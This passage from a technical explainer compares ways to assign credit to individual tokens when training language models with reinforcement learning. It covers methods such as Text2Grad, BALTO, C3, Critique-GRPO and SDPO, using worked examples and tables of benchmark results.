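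A reward on three tokens doesn't stay on three tokens, however. Text2Grad uses PPO, which calculates the advantage of token t as

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\big(r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k\big)$$

Here r_k is the reward of token k, V_k is the value model's estimate just before that token, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. The sum covers all later tokens because an early choice can cause a later error. Suppose γλ is 0.95, each of the three date tokens in C has a reward of −1, and we ignore the value estimates for simplicity. The "1" has an advantage of −2.85, and the word "on" just before it has −2.71. A token five places before the date has −2.21, while every token after the date has zero. Accurate value estimates reduce the penalty on earlier tokens but don't eliminate it.

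The table compares Text2Grad with PPO trained on a single score per answer. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with human summaries, the code column averages four programming tests, and AlpacaEval tests general instruction following.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Text2Grad, labels made without written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
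| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

When GPT-4o labeled spans without first writing out its reasoning, the policy did worse than ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks. Locating errors therefore doesn't help if the locations are poor. Labeling more tokens didn't help either. A version that labeled about 70% of the tokens, many of them function words such as "the", scored 0.196 on summaries, compared with 0.291 for the standard version, which labeled about 30%.

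In code, GPT-4o had also marked 84% of the tokens that the trained labeler marked as poor, but the share was only 58% in summaries and 46% in answers to general questions. The policy improved on all three tasks despite the labeler's errors, perhaps partly because many of the disagreements were about where a span should end.

### Setting the advantages directly

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the spillover by assigning advantages, rather than rewards, to tokens. It targets *hallucinations*, defined here as statements that the supplied documents don't support. When an eight-billion-parameter model answered financial questions, hallucinated tokens averaged 2.8% of each answer, but about 95% of the groups of eight rollouts contained at least one hallucinated answer.

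A 35-billion-parameter evaluator extracts the factual claims from each rollout, checks them against the documents, and quotes the shortest part of the rollout responsible for each error. If a rollout contains "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, the evaluator quotes "11.4%".

A program then finds the quote among the policy's tokens. It first searches the answer for an exact match. If that fails, it searches again ignoring Markdown symbols, then ignoring spaces, and finally ignoring Markdown, spaces and punctuation together. To convert the positions of the quoted characters to tokens, the program splits the answer into tokens again. The same text can be split in more than one way, so if the new tokens differ from those the policy wrote, the program decodes the original ones step by step and records which characters each one covers. If it can't isolate the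 faulty part, it marks the whole claim.

Let N⁻ be the number of hallucinated tokens in an answer and N⁺ the number of tokens in supported claims. The advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ is hallucinated} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if token } t \text{ belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 15 of the correct tokens in summary C belong to supported claims, each gets a reward of 3/15 = +0.2. The rewards for the date tokens add up to −3 and those for the supported tokens to +3, so the total is zero. In an answer without hallucinations, every token gets zero, because rewarding supported claims there would encourage the policy to pad answers with safe facts.

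BALTO can learn from a group in which every answer has an error, because it doesn't compare rollouts with each other. With a pass/fail reward, GRPO would get no learning signal from that group. BALTO ignores how severe an error is. C's wrong date and B's wrong duration both get −1 per token, so an error's total penalty depends on how many tokens it occupies.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions. *Faithful* is the percentage of answers without hallucinations. *Informative* is how often an answer keeps enough of the information from the untrained model's answer. The last column is the product of the two.

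| Training | Faithful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, share of claims that are correct | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| BALTO without positive advantages | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| BALTO with +1 for every supported token | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| BALTO with penalties on whole claims | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

The pass/fail policy avoided errors largely by leaving out information. BALTO made slightly fewer errors and kept more information. The last three rows show that both the balance and the exact location matter. Without positive advantages, the policy became less informative and less faithful. Penalizing the whole revenue claim instead of only the figure lowered the combined measure by 15 points.

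The model that supplied the training labels also measured faithfulness, which could favor every method trained on those labels. A more independent test checked answers to another set of questions against an answer key. BALTO was right 80.2% of the time, and the best GRPO version 74.4%. The results for the smaller Qwen3-4B were less encouraging. Its combined score on the financial questions fell from 57.1 to 37.3 after training with BALTO, because it lost so much information. A separate judge also preferred the answers of one GRPO-trained version to BALTO's in 57.7% of comparisons.

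### Reversing credit inside a successful answer

Errors in successful answers are harder to notice than errors in failed ones. Summary B has an advantage of +2.25, so training makes its wrong "seven" more likely along with its correct date. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that answer questions by searching over several turns. In one PPO run, 29% of the tokens in two kinds of bad step, malformed tool calls and repeated searches, had a positive advantage, so the updates reinforced them.

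Their method, C³, leaves the rewards alone and corrects the advantages afterward. For a token in a flagged span, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A_t = \begin{cases} -\kappa\, q\, A_t & \text{if } A_t > 0 \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The severity q is 1 for a malformed call or an exact repeat of an earlier search, and 0.5 for a near repeat. The confidence κ is the average probability that the policy gave to the tokens of the faulty action, so the correction is stronger when those probabilities are high. The detector is a set of fixed rules, but a critic that locates errors could replace it. If a critic flagged "seven" in B with a severity of 0.5 and the policy had written it with a probability of 0.8, that token's advantage would change from +2.25 to −0.9, and the other tokens in B would keep their advantages.

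With PPO, the correction raised the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 47.8% to 50.2%. With GDPO, a relative of GRPO that normalizes each part of the reward separately, the score rose from 48.4% to 49.2%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, PPO's best success rate rose from 67.4% to 70.8%.

About two-thirds of the PPO gain on the question-answering tests came from a single benchmark, where plain PPO had made the model worse than before training. Fewer repeated searches can't directly explain much of the gain, because plain PPO repeated searches on only 0.16% of test questions. The correction might have improved training in some broader way, but the reported margins of error cover only repeated sampling from a trained model, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Using each token's own probability instead of the average over the action gave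 a final score of 45.2%, lower than without any correction.

BALTO's experiments included a related method called FSPO, which can flip the sign of a token's advantage. Supported claims in a below-average answer get a positive advantage, and hallucinated claims in an above-average answer get a negative one. On the financial questions, the policy trained with FSPO kept 82% of the information but avoided hallucinations in only 59% of answers. FSPO still based the size of each token's advantage on the score of the whole answer, which Li and colleagues give as a reason for its weaker results.

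### Scores for each step

A *process reward model* works at a coarser level, giving a score to each step of an answer. A step can be a line of reasoning or one turn of an agent. Suppose a policy estimates the cost of the plant's six-hour stoppage:

1. Line 2 was down for six hours.
2. It normally produces 40 pallets an hour.
3. The lost output is 6 × 40 = 260 pallets.
4. At $5 a pallet, the loss is 260 × 5 = $1,300.

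A good process reward model would give high scores to the first two steps and a low one to the third. All the tokens in a step usually share its score, so the correct "6 × 40" gets the same low score as the wrong "260". The score also comes without a reason, so it doesn't show whether the policy multiplied badly or used the wrong hourly output.

Steps are harder to define in other kinds of text. Each sentence of summary C could count as a step, but the first sentence contains both the wrong date and the correct duration. Wang and colleagues left their process-reward baseline out of the general-question experiments because the answers had no clear steps and scoring them would have used six to eight times as many tokens.

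Step scores often failed to help when researchers compared them with a single final reward. In the Text2Grad experiments, PPO with a process reward model scored 60.3% on code, below the 62.5% for ordinary PPO. When Jian and colleagues gave PPO a penalty for each bad turn, based on the same rules that C³ uses, the average score fell from 47.8% to 47.1% and repeated searches became three times as common. Jian and colleagues argue that PPO spreads a turn's penalty to tokens outside that turn, as it did with the date penalty above. Both step-score methods were baselines in papers that proposed other methods, so a more carefully tuned process reward could do better.

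### Token-level credit from a value model

PPO's value model can locate errors without labels from a critic. A sudden drop in the value model's predicted reward shows which token made the answer worse.

Suppose the policy writes A, B, C and D equally often, with rewards of 0, −1, −5 and −7, and the value model is perfectly accurate. Before the date, it predicts the average of all four, −3.25. Once the policy has written the "7" of "17 March", only C and D are possible, and the prediction drops to −6. When the policy then writes "six", only C is left and the prediction rises to −5. If each token's advantage is the change it causes in the prediction, the tokens get these values:

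| Summary | Second digit of the date | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.75 | +0.5 | +3.25 |
| B | +2.75 | −0.5 | +2.25 |
| C | −2.75 | +1 | −1.75 |
| D | −2.75 | −1 | −3.75 |

Each total equals the summary's GRPO advantage, but the advantage is now assigned to the tokens that affected the score. B's "seven" gets a negative value although B scores above average overall. "March" gets zero because it follows either digit, which makes this assignment even more precise than the critic's three-token span.

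The value model doesn't explain the drop. It has to learn from many rollouts that summaries with "17 March" tend to score badly, whereas a critic can identify the error in the first summary it reads. Real value models are also much less accurate than this one, which is one reason GRPO removed them.

In 2026, several developers, including Z.ai, brought back value models for agents whose attempts run to many turns. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO. GLM-5.2's tasks were so long that Z.ai divided each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average over attempts, so the company switched to PPO.

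The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same difficulty with a coding agent. One session can produce several training samples, for instance when the software shortens the conversation history or hands part of the work to a second agent. The samples share a final result but start from different text, so a group average has no clear meaning. Because a value model is needed only during training, it can also use information that the policy doesn't have, such as test results.

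The direct evidence for this switch is limited. *T1* (2026), which trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, tried GRPO for only 20 training steps before choosing PPO. The agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after 10 steps and the same number after 20. *Odysseus* (2026) ran a controlled comparison on a difficult video game scenario, where PPO with a small value model improved much more, and more steadily, than GRPO. Adding rewards for intermediate progress didn't help GRPO, and only the GRPO version with a reward for the final outcome improved noticeably.

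Larger batches may narrow the gap between GRPO and PPO. On two simulated control problems, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that GRPO's performance moved closer to PPO's as the number of attempts per update grew. Large batches require little compute in such simulations but much more when each attempt takes an agent hours.

### Errors that are hard to locate

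Even when a critic quotes an error correctly, the program can penalize the wrong words if the quoted text appears more than once. Suppose a summary reads "The plant reported on 17 March that a leak on 17 March stopped Line 2". The first date is right and the second is wrong, but a search for "17 March" finds both. The critic would have to quote more of the sentence or specify which occurrence it means. Quotes that match nothing seem to be less of a problem, as they made up under 2.5% of the total in the Text2Grad experiments.

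False alarms are more common. When people checked 90 of the BALTO evaluator's assessments, 19% of the claims it had marked as hallucinated were supported. With span penalties, each false alarm penalizes a correct phrase.

Li and colleagues corrupted BALTO's labels to test the effects of missed errors and false alarms. Ignoring 20% of the hallucinated tokens lowered the combined score from 53.6 to 48.7, and marking 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated lowered it to 33.2. They conclude that false alarms do more damage, but the test doesn't show that a single false alarm is worse than a single missed error, because answers contain far more supported tokens than hallucinated ones. In an answer with 8 hallucinated and 150 supported tokens, the first change would affect about 2 tokens and the second 30.

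An error may also become visible only after the step where it began. In the stoppage estimate, a critic that checks only the final figure would mark "$1,300". But the policy correctly multiplied 260 by 5 to get that figure, so the penalty would discourage sound arithmetic without directly penalizing the actual mistake, "6 × 40 = 260". PPO helps by spreading some of the penalty back to that mistake, though it also penalizes the correct steps before it. It's better for the critic to mark the first wrong step, which was also the most useful thing to know about the combination lock.

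An omission has no location in the text. If a summary leaves out "Nobody was hurt", every word in it may still be correct. xCOMET labels only the tokens of the translation, so it can't mark a missing phrase, and BALTO checks only the claims that an answer makes. A labeler that has to choose a span anyway can choose the wrong one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique says that a summary "omits key information" about a writer's fear of rejection, but the spans labeled as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training would penalize those phrases even though neither is the problem.

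A developer can deduct points from the whole answer for omissions and penalize specific spans for other errors, or have a model score each token given the critique. A deduction makes the incomplete summary less likely, but it doesn't supply the missing sentence. The policy can learn from rewards to include "Nobody was hurt" only if some of its rollouts already include it.

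## Can a model learn from revised answers instead of rewards?

A critique can identify a missing fact, such as "Nobody was hurt", even when every summary the policy writes leaves it out. The developer can add the critique to the prompt, have the policy revise its summary, and then train it to write the revised summary from the original prompt alone.

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticized and revised its own answers according to written principles and was then trained on the revisions. The second stage used reinforcement learning with a scalar preference model, trained partly on a language model's comparisons of answers.

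### Problems that a policy keeps failing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, tested whether critiques could help when rewards no longer improved a model. They trained several models with GRPO on about 4,000 mathematics problems, then had each model attempt every training problem four more times. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 failed all four attempts on 29% of the problems. Its accuracy on problems outside the training set had stopped rising after about 120 training steps, even with eight times as many training problems.

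For each failed problem, the policy revised its wrong answers after reading one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Verdict:** "The generated solution is incorrect."
- **Verdict and answer:** the same sentence plus the correct final answer, such as 7/25.
- **Critique:** a step-by-step review by GPT-4o that ends with a verdict.

The last three columns show the share of failed problems for which at least one revision was right.

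| Policy after GRPO | Problems failed four times | Verdict | Verdict and answer | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

A full critique helped much more than learning only that an answer was wrong, which helped little. However, GPT-4o's critiques can also include the solution. In a problem about a sphere inside a cone, the critique identifies a faulty equation, then outlines a correct method and states the final answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of finding the error from the benefit of being shown how to solve the problem. In the combination lock example, these were separate kinds of feedback that differed greatly in usefulness.

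Giving the policy the final answer alone made almost no difference, even though the checker tests only final answers and the policy could have passed by copying the one in the prompt. This suggests that the policy made little use of the short messages and mostly repeated its earlier reasoning.

### Adding a revision to the rollout group

Zhang and colleagues' training method, Critique-GRPO, starts by having the policy sample a group of answers as usual. If at least one is correct, training proceeds much as usual. If all are wrong, the policy revises each answer using its critique, and the method adds a few of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. In their tests, a ratio of seven original answers to one revision worked best.

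Suppose the seven original answers are wrong and the revision is right. The average reward is 1/8, so the revision has an advantage of +0.875 and each original answer has one of −0.125. Without the revision, all the advantages would be zero. The update treats the revision as an answer to the original problem, so the policy learns to write it without reading a critique.

A revision often contains steps that the policy would rarely write unprompted. To learn more from these, the method replaces a token's probability p in the training objective with

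$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + 0.1}, \qquad f'(p) = \frac{0.1}{(p+0.1)^2}$$

This multiplies the token's influence on the update by the derivative f′(p). A token with a probability of 1% counts about eight times as much as it otherwise would, and one with a probability of 90% counts a tenth as much. The same weighting strengthens the penalty for unusual steps in a wrong revision.

The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

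| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct revisions | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Revisions worked best when combined with rewards. Fine-tuning on revisions alone improved both models, but less than GRPO did. Qwen2.5 scored 47.1% when GRPO and revisions were combined throughout training, but 43.2% when it was fine-tuned on revisions of its remaining failures after GRPO had finished.

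The verdict alone produced more than two-fifths of the gain over Dr. GRPO for both models, so much of the improvement didn't require a diagnosis. With GPT-4o's critiques, adding a random revision to each failed group raised Qwen2.5's average from 42.7% to 43.3%, and giving priority to correct revisions raised it to 44.0%. The weighting of unlikely tokens added the most, the remaining 3.1 points.

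These averages weight small and large tests equally. On AMC 2023, a competition with 40 problems, Qwen2.5 solved nine more problems when trained with Critique-GRPO than with Dr. GRPO. Those nine problems account for 2.8 points of the 4.4-point difference between the averages.

The critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques, it reached 68.1%, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues claim a gain of 16.7 points over GRPO on AIME 2024 from these self-critiques, but their main results show a gain of ten points, which is three problems out of 30. Longer critiques didn't help. Qwen2.5 averaged 46.0% with critiques of about 2,100 tokens and 47.1% with critiques of about 700.

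### Distilling the second attempt into the first

A more obvious approach is to let the policy answer, read a critique and answer again, then reward both attempts. Song and colleagues found that this mostly teaches the policy to use critiques well. Its first attempts, which are often the only ones users see, improve little more than they do with ordinary GRPO.

They therefore train the policy to give its second answer on the first try, a method called *self-distillation*. For a prompt x, the policy writes a first answer y₀, reads a critique and writes a second answer y₁. The update is

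$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x), \qquad A = r(y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(y_0^{(i)}\big)$$

The prompt in this formula is the original x, without the first answer or the critique. The baseline is the average reward of the N first answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and critiques let the policy correct the other six. The first answers average 0.25, so each corrected answer gets an advantage of +0.75. If the baseline were the average of the second answers, every advantage would be zero, because all eight second answers are right. With the first-answer baseline, the advantage shrinks to zero only when the policy can answer correctly without the critique.

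Wrong second answers also contribute, because their advantage is negative. Training only on the correct ones worked less well in Song and colleagues' tests.

### Learning to predict the critique

Song and colleagues' other method trains the policy to write the critique itself. After each answer y, the policy receives a prompt that asks for a critique of y, and training adds the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid \text{request for a critique of } y)$$

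where c is the critique that the judge actually wrote. This loss comes on top of reinforcement learning on both attempts. Even if every rollout in a group fails, the policy still learns from each token of the critiques. Song and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which they derive for a simplified model, is that rare successes train only a few of the internal features that a task requires, while critiques train more of them.

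They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All scores below are for first attempts without feedback.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
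| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest on puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. A policy trained only on rewards can get stuck repeating a bad strategy, such as declaring every puzzle impossible, and a critique can help it change. The gains on mathematics were only a few points, and smaller still with a different set of training problems.

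The judge was about 30 times as large as the policy, so its critiques could contain knowledge that the policy lacked. Ordinary GRPO didn't use these critiques. GRPO on both attempts did, but it failed to improve first attempts on two of the three puzzles, so access to the judge's critiques wasn't enough by itself.

Training a model to predict critiques seems less reliable without reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to predict GPT-4o's critiques, its average score rose only from 32.0% to 34.8%. Luo and colleagues did the same with short, general comments from a much smaller judge, and the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Short comments contain few reasoning steps, so a model trained only on them probably loses some of its ability to solve problems.

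### Critiques compared with corrected actions

A stronger model that can write a critique can usually also provide the right answer. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues asked in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026) whether the critique adds anything beyond that answer. They studied agents doing airline and retail customer service on the τ²-Bench benchmark and shopping on WebShop.

The student agent attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every action. For each mistake, the expert writes a critique and the action that the agent should have taken. Each training example keeps the mistake in the conversation, adds a message that the action was wrong, and has the agent write the critique followed by the correct action. When the agent is in use, it gets no such message and writes no critique.

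The table shows average success rates for four student models in both settings. One small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, gained far more on WebShop than the others, so the table also shows the average without it.

| What the agent learns to write after a mistake | All eight | Nemotron on WebShop | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| Correct action, with the mistake removed | 51.2% | 31.6% | 54.0% |
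| Correct action, with the mistake shown | 52.5% | 37.1% | 54.7% |
| Critique | 57.4% | 54.8% | 57.8% |
| Critique and correct action | 59.5% | 58.9% | 59.6% |

In all eight combinations, agents that learned only to explain their mistakes did better than agents that learned only the right actions. The average advantage was five points, or about three without the outlier. But a critique can imply the correct action. From "You changed the order before checking the customer's identity", an agent can infer that it should check the customer's identity first. A critique also gives the agent more text to learn from than a single action does, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of content and length.

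Gemma 4 31B also improved when it was both student and expert, by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on shopping. As the expert, it had access to the reference actions and grading criteria, so it wasn't relying on its own judgment alone.

Training on critiques can also prepare an agent for reinforcement learning. In a customer service test with Nemotron, the success rate on new tasks after GRPO was about five points higher when training started from the critique-trained agent than from the original model. Starting from an agent that had imitated the expert's successful attempts raised the reward during training but did not help on new tasks.

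### Asking for an answer that deserves praise

Luo and colleagues' *feedback-conditional policy*, which came up in connection with the reward hypothesis, puts the critique in the prompt before the policy answers. For a prompt x, an answer y and its critique c, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

In the incident report example, one training prompt would ask for a summary that deserves the comment "wrong date", with summary C as the target. Another would ask for one that deserves "accurate and complete", with summary A as the target. After training, the developer always asks for a summary that deserves praise. Bad answers are useful training data because each one comes with a description of what is wrong with it.

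In the next stage, the policy generates answers to prompts that ask for an answer the judge would praise, and the judge writes new critiques of them. Training pairs each answer with the critique it actually received. If the policy was asked for an accurate summary and wrote C, it trains on C paired with the judge's critique, "wrong date", so it learns that C is not an accurate summary.

After the first stage, the policy averaged 28.8% on mathematics, below the 30.4% from simply fine-tuning on correct answers. The second stage brought it level with GRPO. On three tests of general reasoning, it reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used scores.

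The policy learned to use the critique in its prompt. On MATH500, it answered 68.5% of problems correctly when the prompt asked for praise and 17.1% when the prompt asked for a harsh review. Praise for being concise made the policy's answers shorter and shorter until Luo and colleagues removed such comments.

The paper presents its method as needing no verifier or data filtering. But the first stage used one right and one wrong answer from the policy for each problem and dropped problems that lacked either, which required a way to tell which answers were right.

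### Critiques that predict what happens next

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the number that PPO's value model predicts with text, so their critic is a critic model and a kind of value model at once. A single language model does all the work:

1. Given the situation and a proposed action, the model predicts in a few sentences what will happen and whether the task will succeed.
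2. The model learns from what actually happens next. It combines the observed next step with a new prediction from that point, and the result becomes the training target for its original prediction.
3. The model reads its prediction and writes a critique of the action.
4. The model revises the action in light of the critique, and the policy trains to choose the revised action without seeing the critique.

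For a situation s and revised action a′, the loss in the last step is −log π(a′ | s), with no reward or advantage multiplying it. Rewards affect training only through the second step, where the model learns to predict them.

The table compares this method with PPO, GRPO and a variant discussed in the next part. The tests are hard mathematics problems, the game Twenty Questions, and retail and airline customer service on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench.

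| Model and training | Mathematics | Twenty Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 52.3% | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 52.5% | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, choosing among several actions | 56.4% | 24.2% | 29% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, revising with critiques | 56.2% | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 73.4% | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 71.8% | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
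| QwQ-32B, choosing among several actions | 71.2% | 31.4% | 51% | 36% |
| QwQ-32B, revising with critiques | 72.7% | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |

The smaller model gained a lot on the tasks with many steps, while the larger one gained mainly on Twenty Questions and led PPO by only two to four points in customer service. The method had no consistent advantage on mathematics, where the whole solution counts as one action and so there are no later events to predict.

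Hong and colleagues also tested how well the critiques predict success. They used another language model to convert each critique into a probability of success, and these probabilities explained 33% of the variation in retail outcomes. A value model that was trained on the same attempts but outputs a number explained 41%, though a number contains no information about how the policy should revise its action.

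### Would a second attempt have helped without a critique?

A policy that revises its answer gets another attempt, and some attempts succeed by luck. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of failing four attempts in a row. If it then gets four more, it has a 19% chance of solving the problem at least once. Some of the problems that Zhang and colleagues' policies failed four times may have been like this, and their revision test did not compare revisions with four fresh attempts.

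In the verdict-only version of Critique-GRPO, the policy revises its failed answers without a diagnosis, which makes this version a partial control. Full critiques raised the average by another 2.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 2.2 for Qwen3-8B. Verdict-only revision isn't quite the same as trying again from scratch, because the wrong answer is still in the prompt and may lead the policy to repeat its mistake.

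Song and colleagues ran a similar control for self-distillation. They replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the policy's first attempts improved more with full critiques. When they trained with GRPO on both attempts instead, the critiques made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, because nothing in that method transfers the improvement from the second attempt to the first.

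The "choosing among several actions" variant in the table above is the closest thing to a resampling test. The policy proposes several actions without reading a critique, the critic evaluates them, and the policy trains on the best one. On retail tasks, this policy succeeded 29% of the time with the smaller model and 51% with the larger one, compared with 42% and 56% when the policy revised its actions using critiques. The difference was under two points on Twenty Questions, and on mathematics the smaller model did just as well without reading critiques. Reading critiques therefore seems to help most in long tasks with many rules, where the policy might never propose the right action by chance.

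Another way to test the objection is to shuffle the feedback, giving the policy a critique of some other answer, with the usual length and tone but no connection to the policy's mistake. Zhang and colleagues ran a harsher test, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions. The policy's output became increasingly random and its accuracy fell. This rules out the idea that any critique-like text helps, but the effect of shuffling could differ, since a shuffled critique might only be useless while a false verdict actively misleads the policy.

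Zeng and colleagues varied the quality of the critiques instead. The same expert reviewed the same attempts by three small agents, but could not see the reference actions or grading criteria. The agents' average success rate in customer service fell by 7.5 points. The smallest agent's rate was 34.2%, slightly below the 35.9% it achieved when it learned corrected actions from an expert that could see the reference actions.

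## Can a critique assign credit to each token without a scoring function?

A policy can also learn from a critique without writing a second answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in its first answer with the critique added to the prompt. If the critique notes that the date is wrong, the probability of "17 March" should drop while the rest of the sentence stays about as likely as before. These changes can serve as advantages, so no program has to locate the error or decide how many points to deduct.

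*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) turned this idea into a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its *self-teacher* is a copy of the policy whose only advantage is the feedback in its prompt.

### Re-reading an answer with the feedback in view

Training with SDPO repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt x.
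2. A program or a judge returns text feedback f on each answer, such as an error message or a critique.
3. The self-teacher reads x and f, then calculates the probability of each token in the original answer, given the tokens before it. It writes nothing new.
4. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one.

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, f,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}$$

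Suppose the policy is about to write the second digit of the date in summary C. It gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.05. After reading the critique, the self-teacher gives "7" a probability of 0.1 and "4" a probability of 0.5. The advantage of "7" is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and that of "4" is log(0.5/0.05) = +2.30. A token whose probability the critique doesn't change gets an advantage of zero.

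GRPO assigns advantages only to tokens that the policy generated. SDPO calculates them for the 100 most likely tokens at every position, so it can make "4" more likely even though summary C doesn't contain it. The update multiplies each advantage by the policy's current probability for that token, which gives −1.08 for "7" and +0.12 for "4". A correction that starts with a low probability therefore gains probability slowly at first.

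In principle, the self-teacher can address omissions, which error spans can't mark. If a summary leaves out "Nobody was hurt", the self-teacher can raise the probability of "Nobody" at the point where the policy ended the summary.

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B is asked to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. It writes a correct one, and the user replies, "Don't include n." The self-teacher lowers the probability of the tokens that set the end of the range and barely changes the probability of most others. The feedback didn't quote any code, so the model had to infer which tokens to change.

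However, the advantages depend on how far the feedback moves the model's own probabilities, not on how serious an error is. If the critique lowers the probability of "seven" in "seven hours" from 0.6 to 0.01, that token gets an advantage of −4.09, more than twice the penalty on the wrong date, although the plant considers the date the worse mistake. A scoring function would let the developer correct this by changing a weight.

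### Results on programming problems

The main test of SDPO used 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. When an attempt failed, the self-teacher's prompt included a correct program from another rollout in the group, if there was one. Otherwise it included the error output, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. Training used a random half of each problem's test cases, and the evaluation used all of them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts.

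Hübotter and colleagues then tested whether this gain came from assigning credit to individual tokens. They averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so every token in an answer got the same value, as in GRPO. Accuracy dropped but stayed above GRPO's, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback, not from token-level credit. The averaged version can also learn when every rollout in a group fails, because its advantages don't depend on differences in reward.

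They also varied the self-teacher's input. The middle column shows how often the self-teacher solved the problems itself before training, and the last column shows the policy's accuracy after 60 training steps.

| What the self-teacher read | Self-teacher before training | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program from another rollout | 42.4% | 42.6% |
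| Error output and a correct program | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Error output, a correct program and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With error output alone, the policy reached 39.9%, slightly below the 41.2% that GRPO reached in its longer run of 80 steps. Much of SDPO's lead seems to depend on the correct programs, although these came from the policy itself and not from a stronger model. Including the failed attempt in the prompt raised the share of the self-teacher's own programs that gave the same output as that attempt from 10% to 30%.

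A test on very hard problems gives better evidence that error output helps. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, even in 64 attempts, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Until the model solves a problem, there is no correct program to read, so the self-teacher has only the error output. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original Qwen3-8B and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The self-teacher could rarely solve these problems when training began, but its token probabilities still helped the policy improve.

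SDPO relies on the model's ability to interpret feedback, which small models often lack. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO, and with Qwen3-0.6B it was only slightly better. Hübotter and colleagues also tried combining the two advantages:

$$A_t = \lambda\,A_t^{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_t^{\text{SDPO}}$$

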